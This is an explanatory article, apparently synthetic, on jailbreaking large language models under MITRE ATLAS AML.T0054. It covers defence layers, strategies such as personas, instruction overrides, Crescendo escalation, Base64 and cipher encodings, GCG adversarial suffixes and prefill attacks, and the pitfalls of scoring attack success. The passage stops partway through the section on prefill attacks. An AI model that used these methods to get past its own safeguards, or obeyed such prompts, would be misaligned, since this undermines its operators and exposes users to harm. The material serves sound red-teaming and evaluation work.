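# Jailbreak techniques for large language models under MITRE ATLAS AML.T0054: single-shot, composite and Crescendo attacks

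## What a jailbreak is and how MITRE ATLAS classifies it

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a large language model (LLM) to produce output its safeguards should withhold. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help writing malware, and usually add further checks around the model. In most cases, a person can jailbreak an LLM just by typing text, without breaking into a server or stealing a password.

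MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists jailbreaking as technique AML.T0054 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security teams put these codes on their findings so that other teams know what sort of attack they mean. AML.T0054 covers attacks as varied as a one-line role-play request, a conversation that escalates over many turns, and a copy of a model that someone has trained to stop refusing requests.

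### The layers of protection

An attacker may have to get past up to six layers. In a harmless example, a restaurant chain runs a cooking assistant and wants to keep its house sauce recipe secret.

Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) classes it as "alignment" and lists the usual methods, including reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, in which the developer rewards the model for answers that human or AI raters prefer. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model keeps the tendency to refuse wherever it is deployed. System instructions are a lighter measure, consisting of text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, in this case an order never to discuss the sauce. The model processes that order as text alongside the user's messages, so a message can compete with it.

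Safety filters sit outside the model. An input filter screens each message before the model receives it, and an output filter screens each reply before the user sees it. If an attacker disguises a request for a recipe as a chemistry exercise, the input filter may miss it, but the output filter may still catch the reply because it contains the recipe. Neither filter helps much against someone who asks for one ingredient per message. To catch that, the operator needs conversation-level monitoring, which examines the whole exchange. Account enforcement lets the operator slow down, warn or ban an account that keeps probing. It comes too late to stop a first success, but it hinders an attacker who needs hundreds of tries.

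Together, these safeguards are a system's guardrails. MITRE also uses "guardrails" more narrowly, for controls between users, tools and models that check prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and AI agents' actions.

Safety training fails when the model complies, and a filter fails when it raises no flag. An attacker who faces both needs wording that the filter won't flag but the model can still interpret. MITRE made this point in an older version of its entry, preserved in a third-party copy, insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*. Heavily disguised wording can get past the filter but leave the model unable to answer. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers of defense the testers had switched on.

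### What ATLAS is

MITRE and Microsoft launched ATLAS in 2020. In November 2023, MITRE extended it to chatbots and other generative AI (Livesay, 2023, *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities*). The jailbreak entry, created on 25 October 2023, is part of that extension.

ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a variant of a technique. MITRE links techniques to mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so anyone who cites an entry should give its date. The details below are as of July 2026.

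### Entry AML.T0054

MITRE defines a jailbreak as inducing an LLM to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or guardrails, so that it gives outputs it should withhold. In the older definition, found in the copy at insidejob, the attacker puts the model into a state in which it responds freely and bypasses any control. The new definition covers a model that gives one forbidden answer and refuses the next, a case that hardly fits the old wording. It is also closer to how researchers score attacks, one request at a time.

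MITRE formally links the entry to two tactics, defence evasion and privilege escalation. Defence evasion is a slightly odd fit, because ATLAS describes it mainly as avoiding detection by security software, while a jailbreak evades the model's own rules. Under this tactic, the attacker aims to extract information or have the model write something harmful, such as phishing messages. Under privilege escalation, the attacker jailbreaks an AI agent to use tools that the agent can reach and the attacker cannot. The entry's text also mentions command and control, where the attacker uses a jailbroken agent as a channel for directing a compromised system, but the data file contains no formal link to that tactic. In April 2026 MITRE split defence evasion in ATT&CK into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), but ATLAS keeps the old name.

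Most of the entry concerns prompts. MITRE lists nine common strategies and notes that there are others. The sauce recipe serves again as the forbidden content:

| Strategy | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Instruction override | Claims that the earlier rules no longer apply |
| Role-play or persona | Asks the model to answer as a character who has no such rules, such as a talkative retired chef |
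| Fiction and hypotheticals | Places the recipe inside a story or a lesson |
| Separating intent from content | Asks for an analysis, a template or an example that happens to contain the recipe |
| Multi-turn escalation (Crescendo) | Begins with general questions about sauces and moves towards the recipe in small steps |
| Constrained output format | Demands a strict format, such as a table with a row for each ingredient |
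| Obfuscation and transformation | Encodes, translates or paraphrases the request |
| High-priority objective | Presents the recipe as necessary for finishing some legitimate task |
| Affirmation | Adds a word of agreement to the end of the request |

MITRE cites a practitioners' guide from promptfoo, a maker of testing tools, for most of this list. MITRE lists techniques that people try, but does not rank them or give success rates. The techniques can overlap, since a story can contain a persona and either can be translated into another language.

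Attackers can also use software to write prompts, and MITRE describes two approaches. One automates what people do by hand, and MITRE's examples include AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, Crescendo and Echo Chamber. The other searches directly for a string of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and often produces nonsense. Defenders can filter for gibberish, but that won't catch an automated attack that reads like a polite conversation.

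The last method in the entry is to change the model itself. Someone who has the weights can train the model further to reduce refusals, edit it directly, attach a small trained add-on called an adapter, or delete the safety components. According to the older text at insidejob, this can take little effort because many LLMs encode refusal in a single linear signal in their internal layers, and suppressing that signal largely disables refusal while leaving most other skills intact. People share the resulting "uncensored" models in public registries. MITRE counts all this as jailbreaking, but it is a separate problem under the narrower definition, in which a jailbreak is an input. System instructions and better safety training do little against an attacker who can change the weights.

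AML.T0054 has no sub-techniques, whereas prompt injection has three. A report that gives only the code AML.T0054 therefore does not show whether the attacker sent one prompt, held a long conversation or retrained the model. Crescendo, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, is one of the nine items listed in the entry. The term "composite" does not appear there and comes from red teams, the testers who attack a system with its owner's permission.

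### The maturity rating

MITRE rates every technique by the evidence that someone has used it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes that introduced the rating in September 2025, list three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

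The July 2026 file rates jailbreaking "Realized", up from "Demonstrated". Two third-party copies of the entry still show the earlier rating. The copy at insidejob has the older definition, while the one at PromptRiskDB already has the newer list of references. MITRE therefore seems to have rewritten the text first and raised the rating later, by July 2026.

By MITRE's definition, one real incident is enough for the top level, however often the technique fails elsewhere, so the new rating does not mean that jailbreaks had become more dangerous. People had also been publishing working prompts for years before MITRE changed the rating.

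### The mitigations

MITRE lists four mitigations in the entry. Three correspond to layers already described: guardrails that block harmful inputs, guidelines (system instructions) that tell the model to refuse, and alignment, which trains refusal into the weights. MITRE recommends using the three together and warns that later fine-tuning can remove alignment. The fourth, added in July 2026, is an AI red team that tries multi-turn, multilingual, encoded and multimodal jailbreaks. The team uses the successful ones to improve the other defences and adds them to regression tests, which check that jailbreaks already fixed have not started working again.

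Surprisingly, MITRE links input and output logging and access control for production models to prompt injection but not to jailbreaking. It also links query limits to several other techniques but not to jailbreaking, even though the jailbreak entry describes attackers who iterate on a prompt until it works. The two outermost layers, conversation-level monitoring and account enforcement, therefore have no mitigation of their own, although MITRE mentions monitoring in its notes on guardrails and red teaming. A team that used the four linked mitigations as a checklist could easily leave those layers out. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the *LLM Jailbreak* entry but does not yet connect it to any digital artifact, the kind of object D3FEND uses to match attacks with countermeasures.

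ATLAS contains no measurements of how well mitigations work. MITRE writes that guardrails "can prevent" harmful inputs, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

### Prompt injection and prompt obfuscation

MITRE ATLAS lists prompt injection separately from jailbreaks, as AML.T0051, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. Prompt injection uses malicious prompts to make an LLM act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions and follow the attacker's. An injection can be direct, when the attacker is the user; indirect, when the model picks up the attacker's text from a source such as a web page or an email; or triggered, when a user action or a system event sets it off.

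An injection changes whose instructions the model follows, while a jailbreak gets the model to give up something it was meant to withhold. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling AI assistants to praise a certain brand of kettle, and an assistant that summarises the page obeys. This is an injection because a stranger's instructions have displaced the user's, but it is not a jailbreak because praising a kettle is not forbidden. A user who persuades the cooking assistant to give up its recipe has jailbroken it without a third party. The defences also differ. MITRE advises operators to restrict an agent's tools once untrusted data enters the conversation, which helps against hidden text but not against a user who jailbreaks the model directly.

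In practice, jailbreaking and prompt injection often overlap. MITRE's description of direct injection includes users who want harmful content from the model, so most jailbreak prompts would fit under both codes. An attack can also need both techniques. In one ATLAS case study, text planted on GitHub reached a coding agent as an indirect injection, and its framing then got around the model's refusal. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, according to notes hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre. In ATLAS, a jailbreak is not always a prompt injection, because the term also covers retraining a model to stop refusing, which requires no injected prompt.

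In prompt obfuscation (AML.T0068), the attacker hides instructions from human readers or from filters, for example with white text on a white background, data inside an image, or an encoding. White text hides an instruction only from people, because the model receives it like any other text. An encoding may get past a filter and may also put the request into a form that safety training did not cover. The second use is one of the nine jailbreak strategies, so an analyst could reasonably apply both AML.T0068 and AML.T0054.

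### Terms for attacks and access

Since ATLAS does not subdivide jailbreaks, researchers and red teams use their own terms. A primitive is one basic technique, such as a persona or a text encoding. A single-shot jailbreak uses one prompt. A composite jailbreak combines two or more primitives, such as a persona and a translated request, and may also be single-shot. An escalating conversation starts harmlessly and approaches the forbidden request over several turns. Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind, builds on the model's own replies.

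Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, as with a commercial chatbot. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. These terms describe how the attacker found the prompt. A prompt optimised with white-box access to an open model may later work on a closed one.

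A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive one changes in response to what the target does. Either kind can use one turn or several. A tester who replays a recorded escalating conversation word for word is running a static attack, while a single-shot prompt may be the result of five hundred attempts, each adjusted after the last refusal. Any reported success rate should therefore include the attempt budget, which is the number of turns, retries, restarts and queries the attacker may use. A defence that stops a list of old prompts has passed a static test, but an attacker who can see that those prompts failed will write new ones.

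### The kinds of evidence

Much of what researchers know about these attacks comes from running a set of forbidden requests against a model and counting how many succeed. Researchers can compare attacks this way provided that the targets, budgets and scoring match. Some also change one feature of a conversation at a time to find out why escalation works. Developers test their filters for both missed attacks and false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything would be useless. Mathematical proofs about what any filter or training method can achieve depend on their assumptions, much as experimental results depend on the samples tested. Human red teams, some of them working for governments, look for attacks that aren't yet in any test set. Incident reports show what real attackers have done, but only in cases that someone noticed and chose to publish.

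## How jailbreak tests are scored

Researchers usually score a jailbreak test by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or tasks on which the attack succeeds. To calculate it, they need a set of forbidden requests, a target model, a limit on attempts, and a judge that decides whether each reply counts as a success.

### Requests and targets

Researchers still use the request sets AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024), alongside others. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, uses both, plus StrongREJECT, JailbreakHub, BeaverTails and AIR-Bench, with the same judge instructions for all six. ReliableBench (2026) consists of 41 HarmBench requests chosen because judges make fewer mistakes on them.

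Jailbreaks succeed more often on some request sets than on others. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, applied the same nine attacks to requests from two sets, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. The target model failed to refuse 58% of the prompts built from MaliciousInstruct and 43% of those built from AdvBench. Part of the gap came from the sets' different mixes of topics, and the 11 points that remained after adjusting for topic could have been due to chance.

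Some requests in these sets are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The test counts a model as jailbroken even when the request it answers is harmless.

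The target also needs an exact description, including its version, system instructions, filters and sampling settings. Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each word. Because of this randomness, a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it on the next try.

### Success per attempt and success per task

ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. ASR per task is the number of tasks with at least one success divided by all tasks. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts to get each of ten secret recipes out of the cooking assistant. If 20 of the 100 attempts succeed and they yield four different recipes, the ASR is 20% per attempt and 40% per task.

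The gap can become very large. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attack that succeeds on only 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50).

Real attempts, however, are not independent. Some tasks are much harder than others. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the recipes and never on the other half, the average is still 5% per attempt, but after 50 attempts at each recipe the tester has only about half of them. Differences between tasks always make the result lower than the formula predicts from the average. Near-copies of one prompt also tend to fail together, but adaptive attacks may succeed more often on later attempts.

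The original Crescendo paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), tested 50 AdvBench tasks with ten runs each and reports both the share of runs that succeeded and the share of tasks broken at least once. PAIR, an attack in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded in 40% of runs against GPT-4 and broke 76% of the tasks. It would have broken over 99% if each run had independently had a 40% chance of success. Crescendo succeeded in 56% of runs and broke 98% of the tasks.

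Researchers sometimes compare a per-attempt rate with a per-task rate as if they were the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of Llama 2 in which a method based on repeated sampling scored 89% and GCG, which appends a computed string of tokens to the request, scored 31%. The sampling method was scored on the best of 392 replies per request, and GCG on a single reply. To measure the effect of repetition alone, they sent the 160 requests described above to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With 50 replies to each request, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Some of the 83% must come from requests that were never harmful, and Llama 2 is a 2023 model. Even so, anyone who proposes a new attack that uses many attempts should show that it beats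 sending the plain request the same number of times.

### How judges err

The simplest judge is a list of keywords. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses one to detect direct refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". Used alone, such a list would count a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then gives the full harmful instructions, and as a success if it goes off topic without apologising. *Snare* (2026) avoids keywords for this reason and uses a model to judge the reply instead.

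Researchers who use a model as the judge set very different thresholds for a successful jailbreak. In *Snare*, the judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also uses a five-point scale but counts anything above 1 as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful reply with one non-trivial detail. A vague answer could therefore count as a success in *Self-Jailbreaking* but not in *Snare*.

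A judge may also mistake compliance for harm. If the assistant replies "Certainly, here is the secret recipe" and then lists only salt and water, it sounds compliant but reveals nothing. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies that one model judge had flagged as harmful and agreed on only 1,437, about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The human raters were not especially strict about what counted as harmful, since they included instructions that would not have worked.

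The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these replies, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection left out everything the first judge had called safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are this inaccurate in general. But errors on flagged replies matter most, because those replies count toward a reported ASR. Having several judges vote did not solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

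Repeated attempts also produce more false positives. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a judge based on the Granite model wrongly flagged as successful about 1.4% of the replies to the 20 hardest requests. If such errors were independent, 50 attempts would produce at least one false success on about half of those requests, even if the target model never complied. On the full set of replies, the same judge gave a success rate of 4.4%, while HarmBench's judge gave 0.3%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which resends a request with random changes up to 10,000 times, had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed.

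Bin Safi found errors in the opposite direction. Eight models judged the same 900 replies from each of two targets, labeling each reply as a refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. For one target, the share of replies labeled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the judge. For the other, the small model Llama-3.1-8B labeled no replies compliant, while Claude Opus 5 labeled 179 compliant. Llama's labels still matched the reference judge's on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals. A developer who relied on that agreement rate could have wrongly concluded that the target was safe.

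Small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive. Their instructions described evasion partly as retreating into fiction or educational overviews, and several of the attacks make the target model hide a real answer in a story or a history lesson. Bin Safi tested only general-purpose models as judges, each giving a one-word verdict, and judges trained for the task may do better. Without the three weakest judges, the highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest.

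A judge model's safety training can also distort its verdict. The Crescendo researchers used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it sometimes classified a reply as fulfilling the task but still marked it as a failure because the content broke safety rules. They added a second judge to catch such reasoning.

Errors like these would matter less for comparisons if they affected every model and attack equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens if they don't. If the true success rate is α, the expected ASR is

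TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives an ASR of 46%. On the other the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

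### Empty jailbreaks and the jailbreak tax

Even if the judge is right that the model complied, the answer may be useless. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) noticed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that papers often reported success rates near 100% for attacks that produced poor answers. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains requests that call for specific information, and its automated judge scores how useful the reply is. Its scores agreed with human ratings better than those of earlier methods, which had greatly overstated success. Souly and colleagues also found that the answers were poor partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

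That loss is hard to measure on dangerous questions, because only experts can tell whether an answer is any good. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were correct. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. As a control, they used versions about unicorns and other harmless but equally odd subjects.

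They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that a jailbroken model loses:

(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy.

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much a model's accuracy drops after a jailbreak, as a share of its original accuracy. It counts only replies that give an answer, so refusals don't add to the tax. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a jailbreak tax of 25%.

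The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely across the eight attacks tested. PAIR reduced the model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced it little. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss in accuracy was 26%. The tax was about the same across Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

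### Do stronger models keep their capabilities?

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about model strength in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most came from expert red teams or from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Nineteen use a cipher to disguise the text, and the other nine use methods such as role-play and injected instructions.

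Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to reason step by step, and kept the best score, since a real attacker would do the same. They calculated the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy without a jailbreak, also measured with the best of the ten methods.

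Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all the attacks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 with long reasoning, normal | Opus 4.6 with long reasoning, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
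| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

Jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about a quarter on gene cloning and by between nothing and about 6% on the other four benchmarks. Across all models, the relative loss was nearly twice as large on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, as on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Jailbreaks that added more text also reduced accuracy more.

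Much of the difference between weak and strong models comes from how well they decode the cipher. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that models did better on the questions when they decoded the cipher correctly, and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Without a cipher, the loss was in single digits for every model stronger than Haiku 4.5.

This probably also explains much of the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues. Their most damaging attacks have another model rewrite the prompt, and none of the 28 jailbreaks works that way. A model that can decode a cipher recovers the whole question, but no model can recover a detail that a rewrite has dropped or blurred. This doesn't explain everything, because Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model to leave the question itself alone, and some of the errors they show are plain mistakes in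 reasoning. The targets were also different. The 2025 study compared sizes of Llama 3.1, while the 2026 study included newer models that can reason at length. Reasoning at length reduced the average loss for Opus 4.6 from about 11% to 7.7%. Running both sets of attacks on both sets of models would separate these causes, but nobody has done this yet.

Attackers can choose their method, so the smallest loss of accuracy from a jailbreak matters more to defenders than the average loss. Many-shot jailbreaking already caused little loss in 2025. In the 2026 study, one automated attack got past Anthropic's safety filter most of the time, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

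Their evidence is limited because they tested only Claude models, assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, and included many jailbreaks that current filters would stop. They also found a much larger loss, 40% on average, when a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks. The agent was supposed to write in cipher throughout but often reverted to plain text, so a more skilled attacker might get different results.

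### What a report must state

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They list six things that a safety test must specify before anyone can interpret its result:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which behaviour counts as forbidden | Otherwise answers to harmless questions may count as jailbreaks |
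| What the attacker can see and use, such as the weights, earlier replies or feedback from tools | An adaptive attacker can do more than someone with a fixed list of prompts |
| The attempt budget and when the attacker stops | These determine whether the ASR is per attempt or per task |
| The judge, and how it treats refusals, partial answers and empty disclaimers | The same replies can give very different rates |
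| How well the system still handles harmless requests | A system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero |
| The exact system, including model version, system instructions, sampling settings and tool permissions | A different set-up is a different target |

Two reports that give all six are comparable only if their answers also match. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. They recommend that testers choose several attempt budgets in advance and report the result at each one, so that nobody can pick the most flattering number afterwards.

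Other researchers ask for more detail about the judge. Bin Safi wants the full grading instructions and the number of replies under each label, so that readers can easily spot a judge that never uses the label "compliant". Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's error rates for each target and each attack, which requires people to check a sample of the replies. They note that none of this applies to a red team that only wants to show that a weakness exists, since one confirmed success is enough for that.

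## Experiments with single prompts

Most single-shot jailbreaks exploit one of two weaknesses in safety training, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, a user might tell the cooking assistant to begin its answer with "Certainly, the house sauce contains". The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is unlikely after those words because people who start a sentence that way almost always finish it.

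Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns to read far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. For example, a model may have learnt from web pages to read Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, while its safety training included no Base64 requests that it should refuse. It then answers an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

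Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests based on the developers' own red-team tests and labelling every reply by hand. They also changed single features of an attack to see the effect. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when told to start with an agreeable phrase, but only two when the phrase was changed to "Hello!". It answered eight when given rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. These results fit the competing objectives explanation, although the numbers are small and the researchers could not inspect the models' training.

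The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Attack | Weakness | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | – | 3% | 0% |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Required agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Persona (best of four public prompts) | Competing objectives | 75% | 9% |
| Restricted writing style | Competing objectives | 22% | 25% |
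| Request for an encyclopaedia article | Mismatched generalisation | 38% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |

Prompts that combined several of these techniques worked even better, though Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Jailbreaking* that most pairs of simple techniques work no better than one alone.

### Personas, fiction and formats

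Instruction overrides, personas and fiction mostly exploit competing objectives, since each gives the model something to obey or continue that conflicts with refusing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of an educational or research purpose in the same group. Format constraints can also create competing objectives, because a strict style can rule out the polite, professional sentences in which models refuse. Or they can exploit gaps in safety training, which may never have covered an unusual output format.

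Personas were the best-known jailbreaks of 2023. The strongest public one succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. Three of the four personas failed completely on Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. The drawback was that Claude also refused a harmless request made within the same role-play. Other attacks still worked on Claude, and at least one of the 28 succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

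In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks, five of them multi-turn, into working code. They ran every attack on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o (2024), 29.5% on GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025.

Success rates varied widely between attack families. DeepInception, a 2023 attack that nests the request in layers of a story, still worked on 42% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to GPT-5.1. Three attacks that put the request into code or another structured format had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle structured requests well, which gives attackers more opportunities. The format attacks were also published later, between October 2024 and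 December 2025, so OpenAI had less time to train against them. Their newness can't be the whole explanation, because the same three attacks averaged only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B.

Neither study tested a bare instruction override, so these results say little about how it works alone.

### Encodings and rare languages

The Base64 attack worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4 when both the request and the answer were encoded, but on only 9% when just the request was encoded. Wei and colleagues inferred that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, and that readable text makes a refusal more likely. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer only because it was less capable. Its replies to the Base64 attack were unclear 91% of the time, mostly because it couldn't read the request. Wei and colleagues predicted that models would become vulnerable to more such attacks as they learnt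 more codes, unless safety training kept pace.

Zhu and colleagues found that newer Claude models can read ciphers that smaller ones cannot. A model that can read a cipher may still refuse the request, however. In tests by Fang and colleagues, 11 attacks that disguise the request had an average success rate of 26% on GPT-5.1. Two variants of one attack succeeded 90% and 94% of the time, while the other nine attacks averaged about 11%. The gap was similar on GPT-OSS-120B, where half of the 30 attacks never worked but one that supplies the steps for deciphering a request succeeded 82% of the time. Safety training now seems to cover many disguises, but not all of them.

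Attackers can exploit the same weakness by writing prompts in rare languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) grouped 18 languages into four tiers by how much text exists in each, and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model tested. Writing a language in a different script also changed the results, so developers can't assume that refusals in one script carry over to another.

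A rare language doesn't always help the attacker, however. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. The models were safer against plain requests in widely used languages than in rarer ones, but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, probably because a complicated jailbreak works only if the model can follow it. Translation quality matters too. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, ran multi-turn tests of commercial models in four African languages. Using human testers instead of automated methods raised the average success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%, and they attribute much of the difference to poor translation.

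### Suffixes that make agreement likely

Asking a model to open agreeably is a weak attack, since a developer can train the model to ignore the instruction. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, instead searches for a string of tokens that makes such an opening likely when added to the end of the request. The attacker chooses a target opening t, such as "Certainly, here is the house sauce recipe", and looks for the suffix that minimises

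L = −log p(t | request + suffix),

where p is the probability that the model starts its reply with exactly those words. The target repeats the request for a good reason. A suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Certainly" a likely first word, but the attacker would get only a joke.

Because trying every possible suffix would take too long, the attacker uses the model's gradients, which estimate how L would change if one token replaced another. At each step, the attacker uses these estimates to shortlist replacements for every position in the suffix, tries a random batch from the shortlist, and keeps the replacement with the lowest L. To find a suffix that works on many requests, the attacker minimizes the sum of the losses over several requests and models. This search requires the weights of at least one model.

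On Vicuna, an open model, Zou and colleagues got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes computed on open models also worked on closed ones. A review, *From Models to Services* (2026), gives the original success rates as 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4. Against Claude, Zou and colleagues succeeded only 2.1% of the time. They suspect that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

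Attackers who have a model's weights can still use GCG on newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successes on GPT-OSS-20B, although judging replies only by how they began greatly overstated how often the attack worked. GCG suffixes now transfer much less well to other models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes computed on the small model Qwen3-4B worked 24% to 30% of the time on a much larger Qwen3 model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those tests measured prompt injection, so jailbreak rates could differ.

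A suffix that gets past a model's safeguards does little to make its answers less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that GCG suffixes barely reduced the accuracy of any Claude model they tested, presumably because they leave the question intact.

### Forged assistant text

An attacker who can write the start of the model's reply has no need to compute a suffix. Normally a model chooses its first token on the basis of the request x alone. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first k tokens of the reply, and the model chooses the next one from

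P(next token | x, first k tokens).

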